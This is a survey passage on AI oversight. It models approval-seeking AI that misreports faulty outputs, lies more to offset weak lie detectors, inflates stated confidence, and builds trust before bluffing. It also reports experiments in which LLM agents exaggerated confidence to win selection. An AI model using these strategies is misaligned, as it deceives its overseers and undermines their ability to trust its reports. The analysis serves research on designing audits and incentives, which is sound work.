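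A diligent reviewer can still have the wrong incentives. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, proves that delegating a decision to the reviewer helps the overseer only if the reviewer's information could lead to either action and the overseer would agree with the choice each time. Suppose the reviewer in the running example gets blamed for delays and accepts any output with a posterior above 0.40. After the AI reports "sound", even a flag leaves the posterior at 0.475, so the reviewer accepts everything and the average loss is 0.36. The overseer would do better to reject everything based on the report alone, so requiring a human decision here worsens the outcome even though the check is as accurate as before.

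### Over-reliance and under-reliance in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. People can also under-rely on a report, giving it less weight than its accuracy deserves. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found signs of both in the same people.

In a July 2024 study, 1,501 American adults recruited online each judged whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, adjusted so that, for example, about 70% of the statements labelled 70% were true. They could look things up, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their stated probabilities.

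Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. They were right less often than the AI when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%. When the AI was completely unsure, they were right 62% of the time, better than the 50% expected from guessing. These losses and gains nearly cancelled out, so participants were right 73.5% of the time overall, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

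The effort participants saved made their own evidence only slightly worse. Their overconfidence in that evidence was a larger problem. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight but gave too much weight to their own findings.

Radiologists made a similar error, possibly for a different reason. In an earlier experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, they gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information and ignored the overlap between the two. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

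The fact-checking paper attributes the radiologists' error to too little confidence in the AI. If both explanations are right, telling people how accurate the AI is should help the radiologists more than the fact-checkers, who need to learn how often they are wrong themselves.

These studies fit a wider pattern. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did much better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Heydari also cites evidence that adding explanations made people accept more AI recommendations without making them better at spotting the wrong ones. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes over-reliance as a persistent problem despite the remedies researchers have tried.

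### Who judges first

An organisation can show the reviewer the AI's report at the start, ask for a judgement before showing it, or let the AI decide most cases and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Agarwal and colleagues compared several of these arrangements in a second experiment in September 2024. Their preregistered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants. Each judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The table shows accuracy over all statements, including any the AI decided alone, with the AI's own accuracy for comparison.

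| Statements judged by people | What people saw | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| All | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| All | No AI assessment | 68.9% |
| Only those where the AI was unsure | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| Only those where the AI was unsure | No AI assessment | 74.7% |
| None | – | 73.3% |

Sending people only the uncertain statements worked best. It raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with letting them judge everything with the AI's help, and by 1.6 points compared with the AI alone. When people judged only those statements, showing them the AI's probability made no detectable difference.

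Withholding the AI's report from people who judged every case lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. But the test put withholding at a disadvantage, because nobody combined the person's answer with the AI's afterwards, so the information in the report went unused. An overseer can instead withhold the report from the reviewer during the check and combine it with the result afterwards.

In the running example, suppose that reviewers relax when they see that the AI has reported an output as "sound", and miss 50% of faults instead of 30%. The value of a check after that report falls from 0.409 to 0.164, the same loss as in the earlier example of shared errors. If reviewers never see the report, their miss rate stays at 30%, and the overseer can still use the report to reject 120 of the 1,000 outputs without a check.

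A reviewer who knows how the queue works can infer that the AI called everything in it sound. Mixing in the 120 rejected outputs would prevent this inference. Each check reduces the total payoff by 0.1, so the extra checks would reduce it by 12, compared with 216 from relaxed reviewers.

Asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see the report has a similar purpose. It preserves a judgement that the report hasn't influenced, even if the reviewer later revises it. However, reviewers must then work on every case, including those the report would have settled. Heydari cites experiments in which over-reliance fell when interfaces made people engage more deliberately, but these interfaces took more effort to use. *When Thinking Pays Off* cites a study that found less brain activity in people who used AI immediately than in people who first worked alone, but brain activity doesn't measure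 the quality of their decisions.

The fact-checking experiment did not test this order directly. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy possible from combining participants' stated probabilities with the AI's, and it was about the same as the accuracy from sending people only the uncertain statements. However, those participants had already seen the AI's assessment. They also had no reason to misstate their views, whereas a reviewer who knows that someone else will combine the judgements might exaggerate to get a preferred result.

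Sending people only the doubtful cases works well only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The researchers ensured this by adjusting the probabilities against known answers. They also treated both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. With H = 9, an overseer would need a probability of at least 0.90 to accept a statement as true without a check, whereas the best policy in the experiment let the AI decide at 0.69. When the researchers reviewed the labels on 50 statements, they disagreed with three and found three more statements that lacked enough information to settle.

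GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024 but is now well behind the best models. In their August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and it would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. This estimate assumes people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

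### Effects on the reviewer's skill

The arrangement that produces the best decisions now may weaken reviewers' ability to make good decisions later. Heydari describes an experiment in which students did better while they had an ordinary GPT-4 interface, but worse than a control group after it was taken away. A tutoring version of the same model, with guidance informed by teachers, largely avoided this loss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing AI has the same effect on professionals, and that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events in which oversight is most critical.

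Heydari proposes a rule for weighing these effects. Let Δ be the immediate gain from choosing one arrangement over another, L the difference in the value of the skills and habits that each leaves behind, and γ a discount factor for the future. If switching costs nothing, the first arrangement is better when

Δ + γL > 0

For the 1,000 routine outputs at the start of this section, the reviewer's payoff after effort was 240 with no report and 272 with the AI's labels, so hiding the labels lowers the current payoff by 32. With γ = 0.95, hiding them would be worthwhile only if the extra practice raised the payoff from later work by more than about 34.

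The best order of judgement for preserving skill depends on which skill the overseer needs, and the rule doesn't cover this. Judging every case before seeing the report gives people the most practice at the task. Reading the report first gives them less of that practice but more at evaluating the AI's work. Reviewers who see only doubtful cases judge fewer cases in total and may lose their sense of what ordinary work looks like. Heydari notes that delegation can reduce practice at a task while skill in supervision develops. The MASAI trial did not establish how years of working with AI support would affect the radiologists' skills.

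An AI's apparent benefit can grow even as people perform worse both with and without it. In one of Heydari's examples, a person's score with AI falls from 90 to 85 while their score without it falls from 80 to 70, so the apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15. Testing people without the AI reveals the decline, but estimating how much they would have learned if they had never used it requires a comparison group that has worked without it.

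Heydari also simulates a workflow with several specialised stages and too few people to review them all. In the simulation, reviewing a stage improves the skills of both the people and the AI there, which changes where the next review is most useful. Assigning reviews according to current skill produced more, after costs, than the best fixed schedule, and a simple priority rule kept nearly all of that gain. The result assumes that reviewing builds skills and that the organisation can observe how they are changing. Reviewers who skim or defer to the AI may learn much less. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends assigning oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

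## Reports from an AI that wants approval

An AI whose training rewarded approval may adjust its reports to gain approval, much as human reviewers adjust their effort to what they read and how they are paid. In the extreme case, the AI always prefers that its output be accepted, whether or not the output is sound.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. Suppose the overseer sees only the AI's report and can only accept or reject the output. The AI sends whichever report makes acceptance most likely, so the overseer learns nothing from it. In the running example, the overseer therefore rejects everything, including the 800 sound outputs in every 1,000. The AI can't get those 800 accepted by wording its reports differently, because the same wording would work equally well for the other 200.

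Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who introduced the standard model in 1982, studied a milder conflict, in which the sender wants the receiver's action to be somewhat higher than the receiver does. The sender can then still convey some information, but only coarsely. Suppose an AI has completed some fraction of a task, with all fractions equally likely, and wants the overseer's estimate to be 0.1 too high. It can't credibly report the exact fraction, but it can credibly report whether the fraction is above or below 0.3. The overseer then estimates 0.65 after the high report and 0.15 after the low one. An AI that has completed exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both. An AI that has done less prefers the low report, and one that has done more prefers the high report.

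Talk can also be informative when the decision-maker has a third option. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) describes an expert who knows which of two policies suits the situation. Whichever is right, the expert values the first policy at 3, the second at 4, and inaction at 1. The decision-maker initially considers the policies equally likely to be right, and must be at least 60% sure of one before adopting it. Without advice, the decision-maker does nothing and the expert gets 1. With cheap talk, the expert can get 3, and the decision-maker sometimes learns for certain that the first policy is right. An AI that preferred any use of its output to none might similarly be truthful about which use suits the output.

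If the overseer can only accept or reject an output, the AI's report carries no information, even when checking is free. The AI says "sound" every time, and the overseer relies on the check alone. With the original monitor, the overseer gets 0.18 per output, half of the 0.36 it gets when the AI's error rates are fixed. Arieli and colleagues note that in most models of partial conflict, a receiver's private information makes the sender's messages less informative. In one model they cite, a sufficiently accurate private signal makes the messages completely uninformative, even when the sender and receiver want nearly the same thing.

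### An AI that commits to a reporting rule

The AI does better if it can commit to a reporting rule before it sees the output. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow called this Bayesian persuasion in 2011. In the running example, the AI's best rule without a check is to report "sound" for every sound output and for 44.4% of faulty ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it would report "sound" for 800 sound ones and about 89 faulty ones. An output reported as sound then has a probability of exactly 0.90 of being sound, which is just enough for the overseer to accept it. The overseer's expected gain is still zero, because the losses on the 89 faulty outputs cancel the gains on the 800 sound ones.

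Commitment to a reporting rule is more plausible for a trained model than for a person. If training fixes how often a model misreports, and the overseer can measure those rates, the model's behaviour works like a rule announced in advance.

How much could an overseer gain from such an AI when there is more than one thing to learn? Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a receiver who guesses a string of n bits and gets one point for each correct guess. The AI knows the string and wants the receiver to guess 1 as often as possible. If R₀ is the receiver's expected score from the prior alone, the score under a rule that is best for the AI is at most

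(n + R₀)/2

The AI's messages can therefore close at most half of the gap in score between using the prior alone and having perfect knowledge. Because R₀ is at least n/2, the messages can raise the score by a factor of at most 3/2.

When the bits are independent, the receiver gains nothing. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.3, guessing 0 every time is right 70% of the time. The AI recommends 1 for every true 1 and for three sevenths of the zeros, so its recommendations of 1 are right exactly half the time. The receiver follows the recommendations and is still right 70% of the time, but now guesses 1 on 60% of the bits. When bits are correlated, a message about one also changes the receiver's beliefs about the others, which can keep the AI from misleading the receiver as efficiently. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit case in which the score rises by a factor of 39/31, about 1.26, so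 the largest possible factor is between that and 1.5. Their upper bound doesn't guarantee any gain, and it assumes that the AI chooses the rule best for the receiver when several are equally good for the AI.

A second AI can replace commitment. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) models two experts who choose what to investigate and then report separately. In the equilibrium the paper constructs, both run the same investigation, so any disagreement reveals that somebody lied. The decision-maker doesn't know who lied, and so needs a response that leaves a liar no better off whatever the truth was. An overseer can do this by rejecting the output. The scheme relies on correlation between the two sources, although correlation weakens a monitor that shares the AI's errors. But the equilibrium only rules out lies by one expert alone, and two AIs that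 both want acceptance would both gain by telling the same lie.

### Detecting lies

A check can also target the report itself. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) give the receiver a detector that flags a false statement with some probability and never flags a true one. The sender wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the truth is, and commits to a reporting rule that takes the detector into account.

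Their main result is that a weak detector changes nobody's payoff, because the sender (here, the AI) lies more to compensate. With the prior and threshold of the running example, a detector that catches 30% of false claims leads the AI to call 63.5% of its faulty outputs sound, up from 44.4%. The detector catches 38 of the resulting 127 false claims per 1,000 outputs, so 89 faulty outputs get through, the same number as without a detector. The overseer gains only if the detector catches more than 56% of false claims, because the AI is then already calling all its faulty outputs sound and can't compensate by lying more.

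Beyond that point, the AI's best rule includes reporting some sound outputs as faulty. Suppose the detector catches 70% of false reports. If the AI called every output sound, 60 faulty outputs would get through and the overseer would gain 0.26 per output. The AI does better by reporting about 36% of the sound outputs and 5% of the faulty ones as faulty. When the detector shows that one of these reports is false, the overseer learns that the output is sound and accepts it. Of the remaining outputs reported as faulty, 90% are sound, so the overseer accepts those too. About 67 faulty outputs now get through, and the overseer's gain falls to 0.20 per output.

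Min and Ederer also find that with a larger set of possible messages, lie detection has no effect on payoffs, however accurate it is. The AI could use a statement that is false whether or not the output is sound, so the overseer would learn nothing about the output from a flag on it. Overseers therefore have a reason to check the output itself as well as whether the AI's statements about it are true. When the sender's commitment is only partial, a better detector can leave the receiver worse off.

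Results are more hopeful when the two sides partly agree. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, returns to a sender who wants the receiver's action to be higher by a fixed amount b, and who can't commit. He shows that full honesty is possible even with a detector that catches fewer than half of all lies. A lie turns the receiver's response into a gamble between believing the claim and reacting to its exposure. If the detector catches it with probability k and the two responses are a distance D apart, the sender most tempted by the lie typically loses

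k(1 − k)D²

on average, compared with b² from telling the truth. The factor k(1 − k) is largest at one half. When detection is nearly certain, the liar can predict the response to being exposed, and some senders prefer that response to the one they would get by being honest. If senders must make precise claims, full honesty is therefore possible only for a middle range of detection rates and for perfect detection. Allowing vague claims makes it possible at all sufficiently high rates.

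None of this helps if the AI wants acceptance regardless of the truth. Min and Ederer point out that full honesty never occurs in their model or in a 2018 model by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, which has lie detection without commitment. They attribute this to the sender and receiver having no common interest in either model. In both models, a sender caught lying also faces no penalty beyond the effect on the receiver's belief.

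### An inspection game

Suppose the AI loses something when a check exposes a false report. An output is sound with probability p, and the AI knows whether it is. The AI always reports "sound" for a sound output. For a faulty one, it can either report "sound" or admit the fault, in which case the overseer rejects the output and both get a payoff of 0. If the overseer accepts a faulty output, the AI gains g, and if a check catches it, the AI loses L. A check reduces the overseer's payoff by c, catches a fault with probability d and never flags a sound output. After a report of "sound", the overseer either accepts immediately or checks and accepts if there is no flag.

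Suppose the overseer checks a share r of these reports. A misreported fault then earns the AI, on average,

(1 − rd)g − rdL

which is zero when

r = g / [d(g + L)]

If the overseer checks often enough that the AI does better by admitting faults than by misreporting them, the AI admits every fault. But then checks find no misreports, so the overseer would stop checking, and the AI would start misreporting. If the AI misreported every fault, the overseer would check every time, and the AI would do better by admitting them. The only stable outcome is for both to randomise. The overseer checks at a rate that leaves the AI indifferent between admitting and misreporting a fault, and the AI misreports at a rate that leaves the overseer indifferent between checking and not checking.

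The overseer is indifferent when the expected loss a check prevents equals its cost. If the AI misreports a share x of its faults, the probability that an output it calls sound is faulty is (1 − p)x / [p + (1 − p)x]. Setting this probability times dH equal to c gives

x = pc / [(1 − p)(dH − c)]

With g = 1, L = 3, d = 0.7, p = 0.8, c = 0.2 and H = 9, the overseer checks 35.7% of the reports of "sound" and the AI misreports 13.1% of its faults. The posterior after a report of "sound" is 0.968, above the threshold of 0.90.

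Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty rises from 3 to 9, the overseer's checking rate falls to 14.3%, but the AI misreports as often as before and the overseer's payoff doesn't change. To reduce misreporting, the overseer needs a check that costs less or catches more misreports. Halving the cost to 0.1 cuts the misreporting rate to 6.5%.

The equilibrium does not exist if a check costs more than 0.63. The overseer would then be willing to skip the check only when the posterior is below 0.90, and at that level it should not accept unchecked outputs. Reports become uninformative again, and the overseer rejects everything. A check by this monitor can also never be worth more than 0.63.

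The penalty L must also be at least g(1 − d)/d, or 0.43 in the example. Below that, the required checking rate is above 100%. With L = 0, a false report has a 30% chance of success even if the overseer checks every output, while an admission has none, so the AI misreports every fault. The check can't deter this unless it catches every fault, but it still filters the outputs. Of the 860 that pass, 800 are sound, and the overseer gains 0.06 per output, net of the checks.

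An overseer that cannot penalise an AI could reward it for admitting faults instead. If every output is checked, a false report is worth 0.3 to the AI, so a reward of slightly more than 0.3 for admitting a fault would make honesty the better choice. The reward must stay below the value of acceptance, or the AI would start reporting sound outputs as faulty.

Random checking also appears in models with many possible states. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) studies a receiver who can pay to inspect a claim. In the receiver's best equilibrium, senders with the highest states make precise, true claims, senders with the lowest states imitate them, and the receiver inspects these claims at random. Senders in the middle make a vague claim that the receiver never inspects. An overseer who followed this pattern would concentrate checks on the most impressive claims and leave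 modest ones unchecked.

### Committing to an audit rule

An overseer who can commit to a checking rate does better than in the inspection game. If the overseer announces a rate just above 35.7% and keeps to it, the AI admits every fault. The overseer then accepts all the sound outputs and none of the faulty ones, and its only loss comes from checking.

| Situation | "Sound" reports checked | Faults misreported | Overseer's payoff per output |
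|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 100% | 0.060 |
| L = 3, no commitment | 35.7% | 13.1% | 0.564 |
| L = 9, no commitment | 14.3% | 13.1% | 0.564 |
| L = 3, commitment | 35.7% | 0% | 0.743 |
| L = 9, commitment | 14.3% | 0% | 0.777 |

Commitment is what makes a larger penalty useful to the overseer, since it allows the same honesty with fewer checks.

Once reports are honest, the announced checks never find anything or change a decision. Each check costs 0.2, so skipping them all would save 0.057 per output, which an overseer under pressure to save money will notice. If the overseer then checks less often and the AI's behaviour adapts to the lower rate, misreporting returns.

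Economists have studied committed checking since Robert Townsend's 1979 paper on costly state verification, in which an investor can't see how well a borrower's project did without paying to verify it. The borrower is tempted to claim that the project did badly. A contract much like ordinary debt, in which the investor verifies low reports and otherwise takes a fixed payment, keeps the borrower honest. An AI that wants approval is tempted to claim that its output is sound, so those are the reports to verify. Later papers, including those by Kim Border and Joel Sobel in 1987 and by Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png in 1989, studied random audits. As in the table, a modest chance of an audit can deter lies at a fraction of the cost of verifying every suspicious report.

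An organisation can make its commitment to auditing more credible by giving the audits to a separate team with its own budget, or by having a program draw the sample so that nobody has to decide each time whether a check is worthwhile. Seeding faults also helps because it gives auditors something to find even when the AI is honest.

Penalties can also depend on what the overseer ends up believing. *Truth and Deception* (2026) separates the penalty for lying, which depends on the literal statement, from the penalty for deception, which depends on the false belief it produces. Very high deception penalties alone lead to fully informative communication, but the sender's losses grow without limit because nothing ties the report to its literal meaning. A suitable combination of the two penalties achieves the same honesty with bounded losses. If an overseer penalised an AI only for creating misleading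 impressions, and never for false sentences, the AI's losses could also grow without limit.

### Confidence reports with an approval threshold

If an AI reports a probability instead of "sound" or "faulty", the overseer can also discourage lies by scoring the report once the truth is known. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the AI maximizes its expected score only by reporting its true belief. Under the quadratic (Brier) score, for example, an AI that believes the probability is b but reports r lowers its expected score by (r − b)².

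Such a score works only if nothing else depends on the report. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study what happens when the same report also decides whether the AI gets approval. Let β be the weight on the score and γ the value of approval to the AI. If the overseer approves reports of at least R, an AI with a lower belief b will inflate its report to R whenever

β(R − b)² < γ

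With β = 1 and γ = 0.0025, the AI will overstate the probability that an output is sound by up to 0.05 to get it approved. Suppose an overseer should accept an output only if it is at least 90% likely to be sound, and approves any output reported at 0.90 or higher. The overseer will then approve some outputs that the AI considers as little as 85% likely to be sound. Accepting an output at 85% loses 0.50 on average.

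The remedy is to raise the bar by exactly the amount of the exaggeration, to

0.90 + √(γ/β) = 0.95

An AI with a belief of 0.90 is now indifferent between reporting honestly and exaggerating to 0.95. An AI with a lower belief reports it honestly and gets no approval. An AI with a belief between 0.90 and 0.95 reports 0.95, and one with a higher belief reports honestly. The overseer therefore approves exactly the outputs for which the AI's true belief is at least 0.90. Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the reserve and show how to find it for any strictly proper score. The reserve doesn't depend on how common different beliefs are, so the overseer can set it without knowing their distribution.

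They also prove that the conflict is unavoidable whenever the overseer can screen perfectly. An approval rule leaves a score's information intact in a simple way only if it is a straight line, meaning that the chance of approval rises at a constant rate with the report. Under a quadratic score, such a rule shifts every report by the same amount, which the overseer can subtract, as long as the shifted report stays between 0 and 1. But a straight line can't approve everything above 0.90 and nothing below it, and any rule that does gives the AI a reason to exaggerate some reports.

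In the example, the rule can sort the outputs perfectly without a sudden jump: the chance of approval can rise in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.925 to 1 at a report of 0.95. A less steep rule can't sort them perfectly, although the loss is tiny if it is only slightly less steep. If a cautious organisation phased in approval between 0.80 and 1, its rule would not be nearly steep enough.

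The reserve has to be at most 1, which limits how much approval can be worth. The condition is

β ≥ γ / (1 − threshold)²

With a threshold of 0.90, the weight on the score must be at least 100 times the value of approval. If approval is worth 1, as g was in the inspection game, a weight of 1 is far too low, and keeping the threshold at 0.95 would take a weight of 400. The minimum weight rises with the loss from accepting a faulty output. If that loss is 99 instead of 9, the threshold is 0.99 and the minimum weight is 10,000 times the value of approval.

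A logarithmic score avoids the limit in theory, because its penalty for a confident error is unbounded. But if approval and the score both have a weight of 1, the overseer would have to require a report of about 0.999998 to set the threshold at a true belief of 0.90, and no one could expect a model's stated confidence to be that precise. The overseer can instead make approval less valuable by granting it only some of the time. Suppose approval is worth 0.02 under the quadratic score with a weight of 1. Approving half of the outputs that the AI reports as certain, and no others, sets the same threshold of 0.90. The overseer then gets half of the gain from perfect screening.

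An AI that reports 0.95 may believe anything from 0.90 to 0.95. This inflation doesn't matter to an overseer who only needs to approve or reject, but Lovén and Tarkoma point out that it can mislead someone who uses the number later, such as a clinician who reads it as a triage score.

### Compensation and random audits

Another approach is to cancel the value of approval, so that the report affects only the score. Lovén and Tarkoma show that penalizing the AI by exactly γ each time it gets approval makes honest reporting optimal. This makes the reports accurate for anyone else who reads them, but the overseer's decisions are no better than with the reserve, as long as the reserve is feasible.

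Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, build a mechanism of this kind for several AI agents that compete for a few places, such as the two whose findings a coordinator will read. It has four parts:

1. It subtracts the benefit that an agent gets from being selected.
2. It charges the agent for the value lost when its report displaces others, which economists call a pivot charge.
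3. It audits a random sample of outputs, chosen without regard to the reports, and credits selected agents for outputs that turn out to be good.
4. It adds a strictly proper score, also based on the audits.

The mechanism divides each audited credit by the audit probability to make up for the outputs it doesn't audit. If it audits one output in ten, each audited credit counts ten times. The agent's expected payoff is the same as under full auditing, so honesty is still its best choice, but the payments vary much more. In two test settings, auditing 10% of outputs multiplied the variance of the payments by about 15 in one and 30 in the other. The proof assumes the agent doesn't mind the extra risk.

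The pivot charge matters when agents miscalculate their best report. Adding it to compensation and a proper score roughly doubled what an agent would lose, on average, from a misreport that changed the selection. The charge is zero for a single AI that displaces no other agent.

Both approaches require the overseer to know how much the AI values approval, because the overseer uses that figure to set the threshold in the reserve approach and the charge in the compensation approach. When Zhou and colleagues made the assumed benefit wrong by 5%, the share of cases in which their mechanism selected exactly the right agents fell to 46.5%. With compensation and a proper score alone, it fell to about 15%.

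### What gains and penalties mean for a model

For a company that sells AI outputs, g and L can be sums of money. Their meaning is less clear for the model itself, because it has no money and a penalty after a failed check has no effect on it unless its parameters, instructions or permissions later change.

Wanting approval has its most concrete meaning in training. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more frequent if it earns more reward than the alternatives. If training checks a fixed share of the model's claims, (1 − rd)g − rdL is the average reward for misreporting a fault, compared with zero for admitting it. Training tends to reinforce misreporting when this value is positive and admissions when it is negative, even if the model doesn't want anything. A developer who gives a caught misreport the same reward as an honest admission sets L to zero, and will reinforce misreporting unless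 the checks catch every fault.

Lovén and Tarkoma interpret their model in terms of a learned reward model that scores both accuracy and permission to act. γ/β is then the relative weight on permission, and developers can lower it. But the overseer who sets the bar may not be the developer who set the weights, and an error in estimating the ratio changes which beliefs get approved. If the true ratio is 0.0064 instead of 0.0025, an overseer with a bar of 0.95 approves everything with a belief of at least 0.87, and accepting at that belief loses 0.30 on average. The model also covers only one interaction with one yes-or-no outcome, while deployed agents report on many things at once. An overseer who deals with the same AI repeatedly can threaten to withdraw its autonomy, which changes the value of approval.

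An overseer can commit to checks more easily during training, because the training program applies its audit rule automatically, so the overseer isn't tempted to skip them. After training, a model with fixed parameters won't necessarily start misreporting when the overseer stops checking. The back-and-forth of the inspection game describes successive rounds of training better than single outputs, unless the model can tell from its context whether a check is likely.

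An AI's instructions can also give it an incentive to exaggerate its confidence. Zhou and colleagues told agents built on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro models what they would gain from being selected, then compared their stated confidence with the confidence they gave when the question was repeated neutrally. Confidence was 0.218 higher on average when agents were told about the gain, and 95.8% of the agents that could cross the selection cutoff by exaggerating did so. Adding a quadratic score without compensation reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

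When the researchers gave the models a tool that calculated the payoff from each possible report, 75.3% crossed the cutoff under the same kind of score. With compensation as well as the score, 2.1% did. The models therefore acted more like the strategic AI in the theory when they could see the payoffs. Since the instructions spelled out the payoffs, the experiment shows that models can follow stated incentives. It doesn't measure whether they would exaggerate for approval that nobody mentioned, or how large g is for a model whose training rewarded it.

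## Trust and oversight over repeated tasks

An overseer who uses the same AI every day updates their estimate of how likely it is to report honestly, based on each report and whatever they later learn about the output. They carry that estimate into the next task, so a strategic AI has a reputation that it can protect or exploit.

### One round of updating

Suppose the AI in the running example is either honest or strategic. An honest AI has the error rates used so far, so it reports "sound" for 95% of its sound outputs and, by mistake, for 60% of its faulty ones. A strategic AI reports "sound" every time. The overseer starts with a probability of 0.60 that the AI is honest. With H = 5, the trust threshold is 0.833.

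Out of 1,000 such outputs, 928 are reported as sound. Honest AIs produce 528 of these, including 72 faulty ones, and strategic AIs produce 400, including 80 faulty ones. An output reported as sound therefore has a probability of 776/928, or 0.836, of being sound, and the overseer can accept it without a check. If the overseer later learns whether the output was sound, it can use the same counts to update its belief about the AI.

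| What the overseer has seen | Probability that the AI is honest | Posterior after the next report of "sound" | Accept unchecked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.600 | 0.836 | Yes |
| Report "sound", output sound | 0.588 | 0.835 | Yes |
| Report "sound", output faulty | 0.474 | 0.828 | No |
| Report "faulty" | 1 | 0.864 | Yes |

The overseer stops accepting outputs unchecked after a single bad one, even though an honest AI often makes the same mistake. Each good output that the AI reports as sound slightly lowers the probability that the AI is honest, because an honest AI wrongly reports a fault in 5% of its sound outputs and a strategic AI never does. After four good outputs in a row with no reported fault, that probability falls to 0.550, just below the 0.556 that this overseer needs to accept outputs unchecked.

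The overseer's belief about the AI's honesty matters mainly for outputs the overseer would like to accept unchecked. If the original monitor raises no flag, the posterior is at least 0.923 whichever type the AI is.

In this example, an admission proves that the AI is honest because a strategic AI is assumed to always report "sound". A strategic AI that understood this would sometimes admit a fault, so the assumption can't hold for long.

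### Building a reputation and spending it

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, let the strategic AI choose its reports with later tasks in mind. The AI reports its confidence before it does the work. The overseer can then delegate the task for a fee c, or do it without the AI, which always succeeds but takes effort worth e. Success is worth r. If the AI would succeed with probability p, delegating is worth pr − c and doing the task alone is worth r − e, so delegating is better when

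p > 1 − (e − c)/r

With r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1, the overseer delegates when p is above 0.70.

Each task is either easy or hard for the AI, and only the AI knows which. An honest AI reports high confidence on easy tasks and low confidence on hard ones. A strategic AI collects the fee whenever the overseer delegates, whether or not it succeeds. It reports high confidence on a share σ⁺ of easy tasks and σ⁻ of hard ones. If the overseer believes that the AI is honest with probability h, the separation of the report is

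S = P(high | easy) − P(high | hard) = h + (1 − h)(σ⁺ − σ⁻)

When S is zero, high reports are equally common on easy and hard tasks, so the report carries no information about the task's difficulty. Suppose h = 0.2, and a strategic AI reports high confidence on 50% of easy tasks and 75% of hard ones. The overall rate of high reports is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 on easy tasks and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 on hard ones.

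S is zero only when σ⁻ − σ⁺ = h/(1 − h), which is possible only if h is at most one half. So if honesty is more likely than not, the report always carries some information. In the simpler case where a strategic AI reports high confidence every time, S equals h.

This formula assumes that the overseer's beliefs about the AI's honesty and ability are independent, as they are at the start of the game. They usually stop being independent once a strategic AI may have bluffed, because a failure can be evidence against both. The overseer then has to track the probability of each combination of honesty and ability.

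Arghal and colleagues solve a two-round game and find that honest reporting by the strategic AI is never an equilibrium. If the overseer expected honesty, it would take a high report to mean that the task was easy and would attribute a failure to bad luck. Bluffing on a hard task would then not harm the AI's reputation, so the AI would bluff.

Suppose the overseer knows that 60% of tasks are easy for the AI, and that the AI succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. In the last round, a strategic AI always reports high confidence because it has no reputation left to protect. The overseer should then act on a high-confidence report only if the probability that the AI is honest is at least 0.25.

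In the first round, let w be the weight that the AI puts on the present fee and 1 − w the weight on the next one. A bluff on a hard task earns the present fee, but fails 70% of the time. If one failure would lose the overseer's trust, the AI bluffs on every hard task when

w > 0.7(1 − w)

or when w is above about 0.41. A more patient AI bluffs on only some hard tasks. It settles on the rate at which one failure would leave the overseer exactly at 0.25, undecided whether to trust it again. This rate depends on the AI's reputation.

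| Initial probability of honesty | Probability after one failure, if strategic AIs always bluff | Hard tasks on which a patient strategic AI bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 43% |
| 0.60 | 0.21 | 75% |
| 0.70 | 0.29 | 100% |

A better reputation therefore leads to more bluffing. At 0.70 the AI can fail once and still keep the overseer's trust, so it has no reason not to bluff. Arghal and colleagues call such a reputation robust. They call a reputation fragile if it would survive a success but not a failure.

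A patient AI can also report honestly at first to build trust, then exploit that trust later. Suppose the overseer initially puts the probability that the AI is honest at 0.60. In the first round, the AI reports low confidence on a hard task, so the overseer does the task without it and raises that probability to 0.857. The AI then bluffs in the last round and collects the fee. Checking the first report would not have exposed this plan, because the report was true. Arghal and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by Joel Sobel in which a sender similarly communicates more honestly to build credibility.

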